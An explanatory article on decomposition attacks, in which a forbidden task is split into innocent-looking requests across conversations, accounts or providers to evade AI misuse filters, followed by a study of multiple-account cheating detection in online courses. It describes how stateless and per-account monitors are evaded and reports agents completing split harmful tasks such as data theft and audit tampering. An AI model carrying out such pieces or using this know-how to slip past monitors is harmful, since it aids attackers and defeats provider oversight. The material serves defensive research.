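# Splitting a harmful task across several AI accounts, and whether behaviour can reveal a single operator

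## What does a misuse filter see, and what does a second account hide from it?

A large language model is a program, trained on very large amounts of text, that answers written requests. Newer models also work as agents that run code, use other software and carry out tasks with many steps. The companies that offer the strongest models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, forbid some uses, including help with cyberattacks, and place filters between the model and its users to enforce the rules. Decomposition is one way around such filters. An attacker divides a forbidden task into smaller requests that each look ordinary, then combines the answers somewhere the company cannot see. If the attacker also spreads the requests over several accounts, no single account holds a record of the whole task.

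Attackers have already done something close to this. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that Anthropic disclosed in 2025. The attackers had thirty targets. They used outside software to split their operation into small tasks that looked like defensive security work, and gave these tasks to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Anthropic later recognised the operation by combining evidence from separate sessions.

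Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, imagine a user who splits a harmless robotics project into separate questions about battery chemistry, motor torque and sensor calibration. No question rewords another, but the answers can be combined to build one robot. Suppose an AI provider forbids all help with building robots, and a hobbyist wants to build one anyway. The hobbyist is the operator, meaning the person or organisation that controls the account or accounts.

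### The path of one request

The hobbyist can type questions into a chat website or use their own software to send them to the model through an API (application programming interface). The API requires an account and a key, a secret string of characters that the software attaches to every request. OpenAI counts each request as usage by a particular organisation and project (*API Overview*). At Anthropic, each key belongs to one workspace, a subdivision of a customer's organisation (*Workspaces*).

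A provider can tell from a key which customer sent a request, but not which person wrote it. A firm that builds a homework app on top of a model may send all its pupils' questions under one key. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* therefore recommends, but does not require, that such firms add a "safety identifier", a stable code for each end user. The firm can make the code by hashing an email address, which turns it into a string that does not show the address. The identifiers also depend on how carefully the firm admits its own users, and in *Safety checks* OpenAI asks firms to stop blocked users from opening a new account.

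Now the hobbyist sends the battery question, without a word about robots. A typical service has several chances to stop it.

An input classifier, a model that scores text for signs of forbidden content, may check a prompt first. The provider decides what happens at each score and can choose a response other than refusal. Axios, in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), reported that Claude Fable 5 sends certain risky queries to a less capable model instead of answering them directly. The topics include cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation (training one model on the outputs of another).

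If the question reaches the main model, the model may decline to answer, because its developer trained it to refuse harmful requests. If it does answer, an output classifier can check the text while the model is still writing. Users usually see an answer appear word by word, so a late block can't undo what they have already read. OpenAI sometimes holds back the whole answer while it runs additional checks on a user who may be breaking its rules. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes an exchange classifier, which assesses the prompt on its own and then keeps rechecking the growing answer in the context of the conversation. This lets it catch an answer that would look innocent on its own.

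Some safeguards work more slowly, on an account's history. OpenAI's published procedure for GPT-5 sorts requests by risk. An organisation that repeatedly reaches the high-risk range receives errors and a warning email, and OpenAI ends its access to the model if it continues past a stated period, usually seven days. Anthropic keeps prompts and answers for at least 30 days on its most capable models, Claude Fable 5.2 among them, and runs automated safety systems over the stored material because "some forms of misuse only become detectable across many requests" (*Covered Models*). One of Anthropic's examples is an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, hoping one will get through.

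This kind of history has to be stored, but some business customers have contracts under which the provider stores nothing. For those customers, OpenAI's cybersecurity safeguards include additional checks on individual requests, according to *Cybersecurity checks*. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announces an Anthropic scheme that keeps the monitoring data in cloud storage the customer controls.

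The battery question should pass every one of these stages, and rightly, because a cyclist converting a bicycle to electric drive might send the same words. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that, in real attacks, blocking such a request may harm an innocent user, while allowing it may give the attacker a necessary piece. They add that getting better at judging the request by itself does not remove this dilemma.

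### What the monitor remembers

A stateless monitor is a filter that judges only the current request or conversation. Input, output and exchange classifiers are all stateless, and Sun and colleagues say that most language-model services rely on stateless defences. A stateful monitor also uses earlier requests, possibly from other conversations or accounts.

What a stateful monitor can detect depends on what it stores. A count of high-risk requests, like the one in OpenAI's GPT-5 procedure, includes only requests that were individually judged high-risk. If the battery, motor and sensor questions all look ordinary, the count stays at zero however long the provider keeps it. To detect the robot, a monitor has to go back to the questions themselves. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) built such a monitor in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*. It keeps the prompts from each user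 that a classifier scored as most suspicious, and a language model reads them together to decide whether the user, rather than any one prompt, looks harmful. The design depends on the provider being able to trace all of a person's requests to one stable identifier.

The hobbyist can undermine each kind of memory by moving the questions further apart. The table shows how many robot questions a monitor can check together, assuming it keeps complete records within its reach.

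| Where the hobbyist asks the three questions | Stateless monitor (one conversation) | Stateful monitor of one account | Stateful monitor of all accounts at one provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| One conversation | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Three conversations, one account | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Three accounts, one provider | 1 | 1 | 3, mixed with everyone else's |
| Three providers | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Starting a new conversation is enough to defeat a stateless monitor. It takes the hobbyist no effort, and ordinary users do it all the time, so it is hardly suspicious. But the account history still holds all three questions, and a monitor that reads it can work out what the project is.

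Adding a second and third account splits that history. The provider still has every question, but in three separate records, with nothing in the account names to connect them. In tests by Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, a standard monitor caught attacks spread in this way only a fifth as often as earlier kinds of agent attack. A monitor that reads across accounts can in principle do better, but its job is much harder because it must pick out a few related requests from tens of thousands or even millions of conversations, before the attacker finishes and without slowing the service for everyone else.

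When the three questions go to three different providers, the company that received the battery question never received the other two, so it cannot find them by analysing its own records. The companies would have to share information before anyone could see the whole project.

The hobbyist doesn't need a provider's help to assemble the answers in any of these cases, since people can do it by hand. In the attacks that Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues tested, a weaker model under the attacker's control divided the task and combined the answers, while the stronger, guarded model answered only the pieces. The hobbyist therefore turns three innocent answers into a forbidden robot on their own computer, outside every filter.

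### Who holds the account and who gets the answers

The table treats each account as a person, which is often wrong. Sun and colleagues use two terms to distinguish what the provider can tell from what is true. A linkable group is a set of requests that the provider can tell belong together, based on the account, timing, network route or other metadata. An access coalition is the set of requests whose answers all reach the same party, whether or not the provider can tell.

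When the hobbyist uses three accounts that the provider cannot connect, there is one operator and one access coalition but three linkable groups. A monitor that works group by group examines each third of the robot separately.

The opposite mismatch, where several people look like one, is just as easy to produce. Suppose an engineering firm's two hundred employees reach the model through one shared key, without safety identifiers, so the provider sees a single linkable group. One employee asks about batteries for a hand-held scanner, another about motors for a conveyor belt, and a third about calibrating the sensor in a thermostat. If they don't share their answers, they form several access coalitions and nobody is building a robot, but the key's log contains the same three topics as the hobbyist's project. A monitor that treats the key as one person could wrongly accuse the firm of building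 one. The penalty could also affect every employee, because OpenAI may suspend a whole organisation's access to its cybersecurity models if the organisation has not supplied identifiers for its users.

More memory therefore does not always improve a monitor's judgement. Sun and colleagues observe that a monitor with a separate memory for each account can treat cooperating accounts as unrelated, while one with a single memory for all traffic can treat unrelated users as a group. They also prove that it is impossible to tell from the requests alone which of these errors has occurred.

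An access coalition need not have a single operator, either. Three members of a robotics club might each use their own account to ask one question, then paste the answers into a shared document. The club's project group gets all the answers, although three different people control the accounts. Even a perfectly accurate test for common ownership would not link these accounts, and the group would still have the answers it needed to build its robot.

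### Three questions that are easy to confuse

A provider worried about decomposition must determine whether a request is harmful, whether several requests form one task, and whether several accounts have one operator. These questions need different evidence, and answering one does not settle the others, though discussions of misuse often treat them as one.

Classifiers and trained refusals target harmful requests. They can work perfectly and still let the robot through, because asking about batteries is harmless.

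One can ask whether several requests form one task without knowing who sent them, because the question is about their content and purpose. Liao and colleagues' system first retrieves earlier queries that seem to serve the same hidden aim as the current one, and a classifier then judges the collection. Retrieval is difficult because ordinary text search looks for similar wording or subject matter. A search that starts from the hobbyist's battery question will tend to find other people's battery questions rather than the motor question about the same robot. Even a convincing match could be a coincidence, as the example of the engineering firm shows.

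Account linkage means inferring that two or more accounts have the same operator. The evidence need not involve robots. Two accounts might share a payment card, or be active in a pattern that two strangers would be unlikely to produce. Common ownership is not itself evidence of wrongdoing, since an engineer may keep one account for work and another for home, and ask about conveyor motors on the first and bicycle batteries on the second. Once the provider knows that the hobbyist controls all three accounts, it can read their histories together, and the case moves up a row in the table, from three accounts to three conversations under a single account. The provider must still decide whether the questions add up to building a robot, and whether that robot is forbidden.

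Computer security researchers have long called the underlying problem, one actor with many identities, the Sybil attack. *The Sybil Attack*, a 2002 paper by Douceur, then at Microsoft Research, introduced the name to the research literature. It concerned peer-to-peer systems, in which computers rely on one another without a central manager. Such a system may store copies of a file on several machines so that no single faulty machine can destroy it, but the precaution fails if those machines are really one machine under several names. Douceur distinguished the entity, the actual participant, from the identity, the lasting label it presents to others. He showed that without a central authority to vouch that each identity stands for a different entity, a participant can always present more than one identity, except under unrealistic assumptions about equal resources and close coordination.

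In a peer-to-peer network, false identities give one participant more influence than it should have, whereas the hobbyist uses them on an AI service to make one project look like three unrelated questions. Douceur's result does not directly apply to an AI provider, because the provider is a central authority over its own accounts. But the authority in his argument also vouches that different names belong to different participants. A provider that opens accounts without checking this does not know how many operators control them.

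## How much does splitting a task help an attacker?

The benefit of splitting a task depends on what the attacker could have done anyway. Researchers measure this benefit as uplift, the extra success an attacker gets from a guarded model beyond what other available tools would provide.

Most safety tests check whether an attacker can trick a model into giving a harmful answer. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024) argued in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* that this is the wrong thing to test for, because a model might pass every such test and still supply permitted facts from which an attacker can work out a forbidden one. They recommended judging answers by what an adversary could infer from them, but conceded that any proper defence of this kind will make the model less useful to innocent users.

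In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) gave the attacker two models, a strong one that refused harmful requests and a weak one that seldom refused. Many forbidden tasks have a hard but harmless part and an easy but harmful part, so the attacker can send each part to the model that will do it. In one test, the attacker tried to get a working program with a deliberate security flaw, across 300 variations of the task. Claude 3 Opus, the strong model, never succeeded alone because it refused. Llama 2 70B, the weak model, is open-weight, meaning anyone can download its files. It succeeded in 2.0% of cases when asked directly and 3.3% when it did both parts itself. Together, the two models succeeded in 42.7% of cases.

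The 3.3% shows that splitting alone did almost nothing for Llama. The gain came from Claude's work on the harmless part, and it also depended on the weaker partner. Mistral 7B succeeded in 24.3% of cases alone and 49.7% with Claude's help. That was the highest success rate in the test, but the uplift was smaller than Llama's.

Jones and colleagues point out that uplift is only meaningful if the attacker's own ability is limited. Someone who can already write the flawed program could get it from any model by asking for a copy. Jones and colleagues therefore had in mind attackers who want to automate the work, or who use models that are better at it than any human.

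### Questions a weak model can't answer and a strong model won't

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues wrote the comparison as a subtraction:

uplift = r(attack) − r(weak)

Here r(attack) is the share of harmful tasks that the attacker completes with the strong model's help, and r(weak) is the share that an unguarded weak model completes when asked directly.

The formula shows why many existing tests are little use for this purpose. If the weak model already does well, there is no room for uplift. Most models scored above 80% on the chemical, biological and cybercrime parts of HarmBench, a common safety test, after a simple jailbreak (a prompt written to get round refusals). If the strong model doesn't refuse, the attacker has no reason to split the task. Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet answered more than 99.9% of the questions in one leading misuse dataset. If no model knows the answer, a failed attack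 isn't evidence that the safeguards worked.

Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses keeps only questions that a guarded strong model refuses, a weak model gets wrong and a strong model without such guardrails can answer. The researchers used GPT-4.1 to turn existing multiple-choice questions into 4,800 questions that were more dangerous. Several strong models that seldom refuse agreed on the answers to 4,042 of them, which the researchers took as a sign that those answers were right. Claude refused 1,227 of those. Of the questions Claude refused, only 50 on biology and some on cybersecurity were hard enough that the weak models got them wrong in at least four of five attempts.

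The table shows how often an attacker got the right answers to the biology questions by asking directly, by using the most successful of four jailbreaks, and by using an improved version of the splitting attack.

| Strong model | Asked directly | Best jailbreak | Split questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 67.3% | 65.6% |
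| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% |

Splitting worked no better than a good jailbreak against the two Claude models and Gemini. It worked clearly better against GPT-5, where jailbreaks had mostly stopped working. This is worrying for developers because better refusals may push attackers towards splitting.

GPT-5's rise from 1.3% to 50.6% overstates the uplift. A refusal counts as a wrong answer, so a model that refuses nearly everything scores worse than someone guessing. The proper comparison is with the weak model, which scored about as well as chance. If each question has four options, guessing gives 25%, and the uplift is about 26 percentage points instead of 49.

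Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues also found that splitting made results worse on harmless questions, which the strong model would answer directly. An attacker loses some accuracy by asking in pieces, so splitting helps only when refusals would have reduced accuracy more.

### Agents that carry out the pieces

In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested agents that carry out tasks, which is closer to committing a crime than answering test questions is. Their benchmark, DecompBench, which they presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, contains 253 harmful tasks in a closed environment with working databases, code repositories and messaging systems. The tasks include stealing data, falsifying invoices and tampering with audit records.

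Kothamasu and colleagues built harmful tasks from smaller pieces. Earlier researchers had usually split up an existing harmful task, which could leave pieces that still looked harmful or fit together in a way no real attacker would choose. Kothamasu's team wrote 101 templates by hand, each a diagram of steps with arrows showing which step needs another's result. Software filled in the steps with ordinary actions, such as reading a database or posting a message, and a language model described the plan as a single harmful instruction. The whole task had to be harmful, need several dependent steps, divide into harmless pieces and be too hard for a weak model that doesn't refuse requests.

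In the test, GPT-4o divided each task into six pieces on average, using only the harmful instruction and the environment, as an attacker would. Three safety classifiers that saw each piece alone rated about 97% of the pieces harmless. The researchers then gave the pieces to seven agents one at a time and cleared the conversation after each piece, to imitate an attacker who uses a different account for every one.

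Six of the seven agents refused between 88.3% and 96.4% of the whole tasks. When the tasks came in pieces, those six refused at least one piece in only 5.5% to 16.6% of tasks. They fully completed at most 2.8% of the whole tasks, but between 42.7% and 68.3% of the split ones. The seventh agent, Qwen3-Coder-30B, refused far fewer of the whole tasks, and splitting raised its success rate from 15.7% to 32.0%.

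Few of the remaining failures were due to refusals. Between 68% and 97% of the split tasks that agents did not complete failed because the agent could not operate the software properly. The stronger agents, GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, completed fewer split tasks than the smaller GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. After reading the records, the researchers attributed this to overthinking.

To check for uplift, DecompBench also gave the whole tasks to Llama 3.1 8B with its refusals removed. The model didn't refuse any of them, but it didn't complete any either. This is a weak check, because Llama 3.1 8B is small and an attacker could download a much larger model. GLM-5.3, one of the seven agents, is open-weight. With its refusals removed, it might complete some of these tasks whole, and the attacker would then not need to split them. DecompBench is therefore stronger evidence that guarded agents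 will do the work than that attackers need them.

### How well the pieces hide

A provider that notices an attack in time can still stop it after the model has answered the first few pieces. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues tested how well Llama Guard 3, a small safety classifier, could tell pieces of refused questions from pieces of questions that models answer freely. Their score was the chance that the classifier rates a random harmful prompt as more harmful than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Llama Guard 3 scored 0.60 on split questions and 0.71 on jailbreaks. Training it on examples of the attacks raised the scores to 0.76 and 0.89.

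Their stateful monitor did better. With a larger model, Llama 3 70B, the score rose from 0.71 for single prompts to 0.86 for a user's stored prompts. This is good evidence for stateful monitoring of a single account, although the false-positive rate (here, the share of innocent users flagged) rose sharply when harmful prompts made up a small part of a user's traffic.

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues tested the harder case, in which no single account would hold all the pieces. They used ten hard exercises from Cybench, a set of security puzzles in which the solver must find a hidden string. An open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, was given the full task and acted as supervisor. It assigned narrow jobs to agents running GPT-5.2, each of which started with an empty conversation and was never given the whole objective. The supervisor solved none of the exercises alone. With help from up to ten agents,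 it solved 36.7% when it described the jobs as ordinary engineering and 40.0% when it did not disguise them. With a limit of twenty agents, the success rate fell to 20.0%.

At a modest false-positive rate, the standard monitor caught only about a fifth of the distributed attacks, but nearly all those that split the task within one conversation. The distributed attacks could also take more than twice as many actions before detection. An attack within one conversation typically got as far as breaking into the target before the monitor detected it, while a distributed attack could get through nearly the whole exploit.

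Most of the supervisor's gain, from 0% to about 40%, seems to come from having a stronger model do the work rather than from splitting the task. GPT-5.2 was willing to do such exercises whole, and it solved 44.4% of a related set of twelve when given the full task directly. Splitting can add ability too, but this depends on the method. On the same twelve, the best method for splitting a task within one conversation solved 63.9%, while a poorer one solved only 27.8%.

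Brown, Bhargav and colleagues also tried a stronger supervisor, GLM-5, which solved 90% of the ten exercises both alone and with disguised help from GPT-5.2. An attacker who already had GLM-5 would gain no ability from this arrangement, and would expose part of the work to another company's monitor. The same attack can therefore provide large uplift or none, depending on which model the attacker starts with. Uplift will also shrink as open-weight models improve, even if the guarded models' safeguards don't change.

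### Do larger models give more useful pieces?

Liao and colleagues offer a mathematical reason to expect so. Suppose an attacker asks k harmless-looking questions in separate sessions and combines the answers. Let R be the probability that the result is forbidden material. Let R* be the same probability if the answers came from a perfect imitation of the training data, and let Δ measure how far the model's answers depart, on average, from that imitation. Their theorem states:

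|R − R*| ≤ √(kΔ/2)

Larger models usually have a smaller Δ, which forces R closer to R*. R* is high when the training data contain enough scattered facts to reconstruct the forbidden material, and a good enough imitation will then be dangerous too. If those facts are missing, R* is low and the theorem does not imply any danger.

However, the bound is loose. Two probabilities can never differ by more than 1, so with five questions the theorem gives no useful limit once Δ reaches 0.4. Δ covers a whole answer, so an average departure of 0.004 per token (a word or part of a word) adds up to 0.4 after 100 tokens. The theorem describes a way larger models could become more dangerous, but a provider can't use it to measure how dangerous a particular model is.

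Liao and colleagues tested this more directly, using 600 harmful aims, fifty in each of twelve areas ranging from bioterrorism to cheating in exams. A Qwen model with its refusals removed split each aim into five neutral questions and combined the answers. Only the model answering the questions varied. Four AI judges compared the combined results in pairs and chose the one that would help more with the original aim. In both the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, larger models generally gave more useful answers than smaller ones.

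GPT-5.2 refused 1.8% of the questions outright and partly refused another 19.2%, the highest partial refusal rate of any model tested. In a partial refusal, the model declines to help with the harmful purpose but still gives relevant information, such as an explanation of the legitimate version of the same activity. A reader may think the safeguard worked, but the attacker still gets the useful information. DeepSeek-Chat refused 11.1% outright, and its combined results tended to be less useful to the attacker.

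It is hard to say how much the partial refusals contributed, because GPT-5.2 also answered 79% of the questions without any refusal. The judges were not very reliable. When they compared GPT-5.2 with the largest Qwen3 model, all four picked the same winner for only 20.5% of the aims. When they rated usefulness from 0 to 1, even the smallest Qwen3 model scored 0.85, which suggests that they scored confident text too highly. The study did not include direct requests for the harmful material, so it compares the models as helpers but does not measure uplift.

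### Real attacks, and what counts as a separate account

All these experiments measure success at exercises. Answering a multiple-choice biology question correctly does not show that someone could do the laboratory work, and security puzzles have known solutions and no defenders. Real cases are messier, but they confirm that attackers do split tasks.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the espionage campaign against thirty targets led to a handful of break-ins. The attackers' software combined results from separate sessions, but the attackers also claimed to work for legitimate security firms, so the break-ins cannot be attributed to splitting alone.

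Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* (August 2026) draws on prompt logs that criminals and other users left on their computers. In those logs, splitting risky work across sessions and files was an effective way past safeguards, but so was simply claiming to own the target. What people achieved depended largely on the skill they already had. The logs come from people careless enough to leave them behind, so more cautious attackers may behave differently.

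Neither investigation shows an attacker deliberately spreading one task over several accounts. Anthropic banned more than one account but does not say how the attackers divided the work among them. Cisco Talos describes separate sessions, files and agents. AI providers have reported distillation campaigns in which operators used many accounts, but those operators wanted to collect answers in bulk, not to hide the parts of one forbidden task.

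The experiments have a similar gap. Jones and colleagues studied separate requests, as did Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues. Liao and colleagues studied separate sessions. Kothamasu and colleagues and Brown, Bhargav and colleagues both set out to represent separate accounts, but they only gave the model an empty conversation for each piece of the task.

For a stateless monitor, an empty conversation is a fair substitute for a separate account. But a real account also has a payment card, login times and a history of use. The success rates therefore apply to an attacker whose accounts the provider has failed to connect, and don't measure how often a provider could connect them.

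## How did online-course researchers find one learner behind several accounts?

Researchers who study cheating in online courses have been trying since 2015 to link accounts that belong to the same learner. They have an advantage because thousands of learners answer the same questions, whereas users of an AI service write their own.

Massive open online courses, or MOOCs, are university courses that anyone can join over the internet, often free. Harvard and MIT offer theirs on the edX platform. A learner who earns enough points, commonly 60%, gets a certificate. In many of these courses, learners who have answered a question can click "show answer" to see the correct solution. The button usually appears too late to improve the score on that account, but the learner can still submit the answer from a second account.

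Northcutt, Ho and Chuang named this trick CAMEO (Copying Answers using Multiple Existences Online) in *Detecting and Preventing "Multiple-Account" Cheating in Massive Open Online Courses* (2015). The learner guesses at a question with a harvester account, looks up the solution, and submits it from a master account, which gets the credit. edX allows each person only one account, so merely having a harvester account breaks the rules. The researchers noticed the practice because some people were answering questions "faster than is humanly possible", as Chuang put it in an article by MIT Open Learning, the university's online-education office.

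### The gap between looking and answering

edX keeps a clickstream for every account, a time-stamped record of what the account does on the site. Northcutt's team took every pair of accounts in a course and tested it in both directions, with each account in turn as the possible harvester. For each question where the possible harvester had clicked "show answer" and the possible master had submitted the correct answer, they calculated a time gap:

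Δt = time of the master's correct submission − time the harvester viewed the answer

If the harvester viewed the answer at 14:00:10 and the master submitted it at 14:00:22, the gap is +12 seconds. If the master had submitted it at 13:59:50, the gap would be −20 seconds, and the answer could not have come from that click.

A single gap means little, but the gaps across a whole course form a pattern. Two strangers who study at unrelated times produce long gaps, some positive and some negative. Roommates who work side by side produce short gaps, but each is sometimes ahead. If one learner joined the course a week after another, nearly all the gaps are positive but long. A learner who copies between two accounts produces gaps that are positive and short.

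Northcutt and colleagues counted a pair as CAMEO only if it passed five filters.

The first filter concerns the order of events. Let π be the underlying share of gaps that are positive. The researchers wanted to be at least 90% sure that π was above 0.9. They couldn't simply use the share they observed, because a pair with three positive gaps out of three has a perfect record that could easily be luck. They therefore started from a prior, a probability distribution that describes what π might be before anyone looks at the pair. Theirs was Beta(0.5, 0.5), a shallow U-shaped curve that puts more weight near 0 and 1 than in the middle. This suits MOOCs, where one learner is often ahead of another for the whole course. If x of a pair's n gaps are positive, the updated distribution is:

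π ~ Beta(0.5 + x, 0.5 + n − x)

The pair passes if this distribution puts at least 90% of its probability above 0.9.

| Positive gaps | Updated distribution | Probability that π is above 0.9 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 of 12 | Beta(12.5, 0.5) | 89.2% | Fails |
| 13 of 13 | Beta(13.5, 0.5) | 90.5% | Passes |
| 28 of 29 | Beta(28.5, 1.5) | 89.1% | Fails |
| 29 of 30 | Beta(29.5, 1.5) | 90.1% | Passes |

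A pair with a perfect record therefore needs at least 13 shared questions to be detected, and one gap in the wrong order raises that to 30. The courses had 141 graded questions on average, so a learner who copied throughout would leave more than enough evidence, though someone who copied only a dozen answers would go undetected.

The second filter required at least 90% of the gaps to be shorter than five minutes, which excluded learners who merely started a week later. The researchers plotted the number of flagged users against the cutoff and chose five minutes because the number rose steeply up to about that point and changed little after it.

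The third filter requires that the master account earned a certificate and the harvester account did not, because an account that earns its own certificate might belong to a real learner who knows the subject.

The fourth filter requires the accounts to be linked through an IP address, the number that identifies a device or network on the internet. Devices in one home often share an address. The researchers noted the address each account used most in each course and grouped accounts that had the same one. They then merged groups that had an account or address in common until no more could be merged, a procedure called transitive closure. Suppose account A shares an address with account C in one course, and C shares a different address with account B in another. A and B end up in the same group, even if they never used the same address. This helps catch a learner who studies in several places,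 but it can also group two strangers who have each lived with the same roommate.

The fifth filter drops pairs from groups in which ten or more accounts share an address. It is meant to protect people in classrooms and internet cafés, where so many learners use one connection that some pairs will show a suspicious pattern by chance.

### 1,237 certificates

Northcutt's team applied the filters to 115 Harvard and MIT courses that ran between autumn 2012 and spring 2015. The courses had 1.9 million enrolments and awarded 155,301 certificates. The method attributed 1,237 of those certificates to CAMEO, earned by 657 users with the help of 674 harvester accounts. These made up 0.8% of all certificates, and 1.3% of those awarded in the 69 courses where the method found any cases.

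Accounts with many certificates were much more likely to be flagged. Of the 73 with at least twenty, 18 had apparently used CAMEO at least once. Repeated testing may explain some of this difference, since an account that completes twenty courses has twenty chances to be flagged, rightly or wrongly.

The researchers called their total a lower bound, because they had set every filter to miss cheats rather than accuse innocent people.

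Bao, Chen and Hauff (2017), in *On the Prevalence of Multiple-Account Cheating in Massive Open Online Learning*, repeated the method on ten edX courses from Delft University of Technology. They attributed 137 certificates to CAMEO and reported a rate of 1.89%. That rate matches their data only if the one course without cases is left out, and across all ten courses it is 1.68%. The nine-course rate is the right one to compare with the 1.3% from Harvard and MIT, which also leaves out courses without cases, and the two are fairly close.

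The rate ranged from zero in a course on political debate to 6.9% in one on urban sewage treatment. Bao and colleagues also recalculated the grades without the copied answers and found that 125 of the 137 certificate holders would have failed. If the method identified them correctly, most were using the second account to get the certificate rather than to get past an occasional hard question.

In the replication, another team applied the same rules to different courses and got a similar rate. This doesn't show that the rules identify the right people, because if the filters misclassified some innocent behaviour at Harvard and MIT, they could have done the same at Delft.

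### Looser rules and five times as many cheats

*Copying@Scale* (Alexandron, Ruipérez-Valiente and colleagues, 2017) examined a single MIT physics course in much more detail. Of the 502 people who earned certificates, the five-filter method had flagged 12 (2.4%). The paper's method flagged 65 (12.9%), including all 12.

They also began with IP addresses. They linked each account to every address it used during the course, then grouped accounts that were connected by a shared address, either directly or through a chain of other accounts. The researchers called each group an IP group, which in mathematical terms is the accounts in a connected component. The five-filter method considered only the address each account used most, whereas here one shared address at any time during the course was enough. Accounts from two households could therefore be grouped together if both had been used at the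 same library.

For each correct answer, the researchers checked whether another account in the same group had obtained the answer to that question in the previous 24 hours, either by clicking "show answer" or by guessing until the platform marked an answer correct. They then applied six filters, in order, to the resulting list of suspicious pairs.

| What the pair must satisfy | Reason | Share of remaining pairs removed |
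|---|---|---|
| The harvester earns no certificate | An account that earns one may belong to a real learner | 34% |
| At least 10 answers appear copied | A few matches could be coincidence | 50.6% |
| More than 5% of the master's correct answers appear copied | Copying should matter to the master's result | 2% |
| The master submits at least 6 copied answers within 30 seconds of opening the question | Few people can solve a physics problem so quickly | 4.5% |
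| A master uses more than 55% of the questions the harvester worked on | An account created to harvest should do little else | 50.3% |
| The harvester never copies from the master | Study partners would help each other | 7.1% |

About one in seven of the original pairs survived all six.

Alexandron and colleagues gave several reasons why the earlier method had missed so many. Some learners harvested up to 40 answers in a row before entering any of them in the master account, which made many of the gaps longer than five minutes. Other lookups appeared to come after the master account's answer because several parts of a question shared one "show answer" button. If a learner solved part (a) honestly in the master account and then used the harvester to look up part (b), the click also counted as a late look at part (a). The five-filter method missed seven of the ten accounts that copied most.

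An appendix to *Copying@Scale* shows how the number of flagged certificate earners grew as the researchers loosened one setting after another:

| Setting | Certificate earners flagged |
|---|---|
| Same address, five-minute window, "show answer" clicks only | 23 |
| Also accounts linked through an IP group, with a limit of 10 accounts | 25 |
| Also answers found by repeated guessing | 27 |
| Window extended to 24 hours | 41 |
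| Limit on shared addresses and groups raised from 10 accounts to 100 | 65 |

The biggest increase, 24 of the 65, came from the last change, which weakened the protection for people who share an address. Each change might have added a different number if the order had been different. The researchers made the last change because they had found real cheats in the larger groups. To compensate, they raised the threshold in the third filter and added the fourth. Those filters removed only 2% and 4.5% of the pairs that reached them, so they made up for little of the lost protection.

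Alexandron's team argued that 12.9% was much closer to the truth than 2.4%. They are probably right that the earlier method missed many cheats, since a learner who harvests answers in batches is still copying. How sure we can be that all of the additional 53 were cheats, and that each was one person with two accounts, depends on how well anyone could check.

### Courses that make copying harder

A course team can also reduce CAMEO without identifying anyone. It can withhold the answers until the deadline has passed. Or it can give each account different numbers in the same problem, such as a ramp at 20 degrees for one and 35 degrees for another, so that the answer from the harvester account is wrong for the master account.

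Northcutt's team compared 37 courses in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. An average of 0.1% of certificates involved CAMEO in the 18 courses that used such measures for at least half of their questions, compared with 1.2% in the other 19. The measures seem to cut cheating to a twelfth, but part of the drop may come from the detection method. It relies on "show answer" clicks, so when a course withholds the answers, there are no time gaps to measure before the deadline. It would also miss learners who found the answers by guessing.

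The results from the physics course, where the researchers also looked for guessing, are more modest. Learners had harvested 4.1% of correct submissions to questions with randomised numbers and 6.1% of those to other questions. The button was supposed to be off in the chapter quizzes, but someone left it on in one by mistake. Learners had harvested 6.4% of submissions in that quiz, compared with an average of 3.8% in the others. Because of this mistake, the comparison between quizzes is closer to an experiment than a comparison between different courses is.

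Both measures have drawbacks. Quick feedback helps people learn, and Alexandron's team described withholding it from everyone because of a few cheats as a kind of collective punishment. They recommended randomising questions first and delaying answers only where a lot of marks are at stake. But good variations take effort to write, and learners can sometimes work out how the answer changes with the numbers.

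### What counts as proof

None of these researchers had a list of known cheaters to test their methods against. Bao's team pointed out that platforms are reluctant to confront learners without proof, and learners are reluctant to confess.

Alexandron's team picked ten of the 65 masters at random, read the logs of those accounts and their harvesters, and judged all ten to be genuine. From this they concluded with 90% confidence that at least 52 of the 65, a little over 10% of the certificate earners, were genuine. If only 52 had been, a random sample of ten would have contained no innocent account about one time in eleven. The calculation allows for sampling error but not for mistakes in judgement. The people who read the logs had also designed the filters, and they used the same kind of evidence as the filters.

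An earlier version of the method flagged people who had apparently copied as little as 1% of their correct answers. The researchers checked four of those between 1% and 5% and decided that one was not a cheat, so they raised the threshold to 5%. Four cases are too few to give a useful false-positive rate, but they show that innocent people could pass the other filters.

The team also compared the gaps in flagged pairs of accounts with those in random pairs. Half of the flagged gaps were shorter than 70 seconds, and the random pairs had a very different pattern. This is good evidence that the flagged pairs weren't just strangers who happened to submit at similar times. But friends who pass answers to each other would also differ from random pairs, so the comparison can't show that one person controls both accounts.

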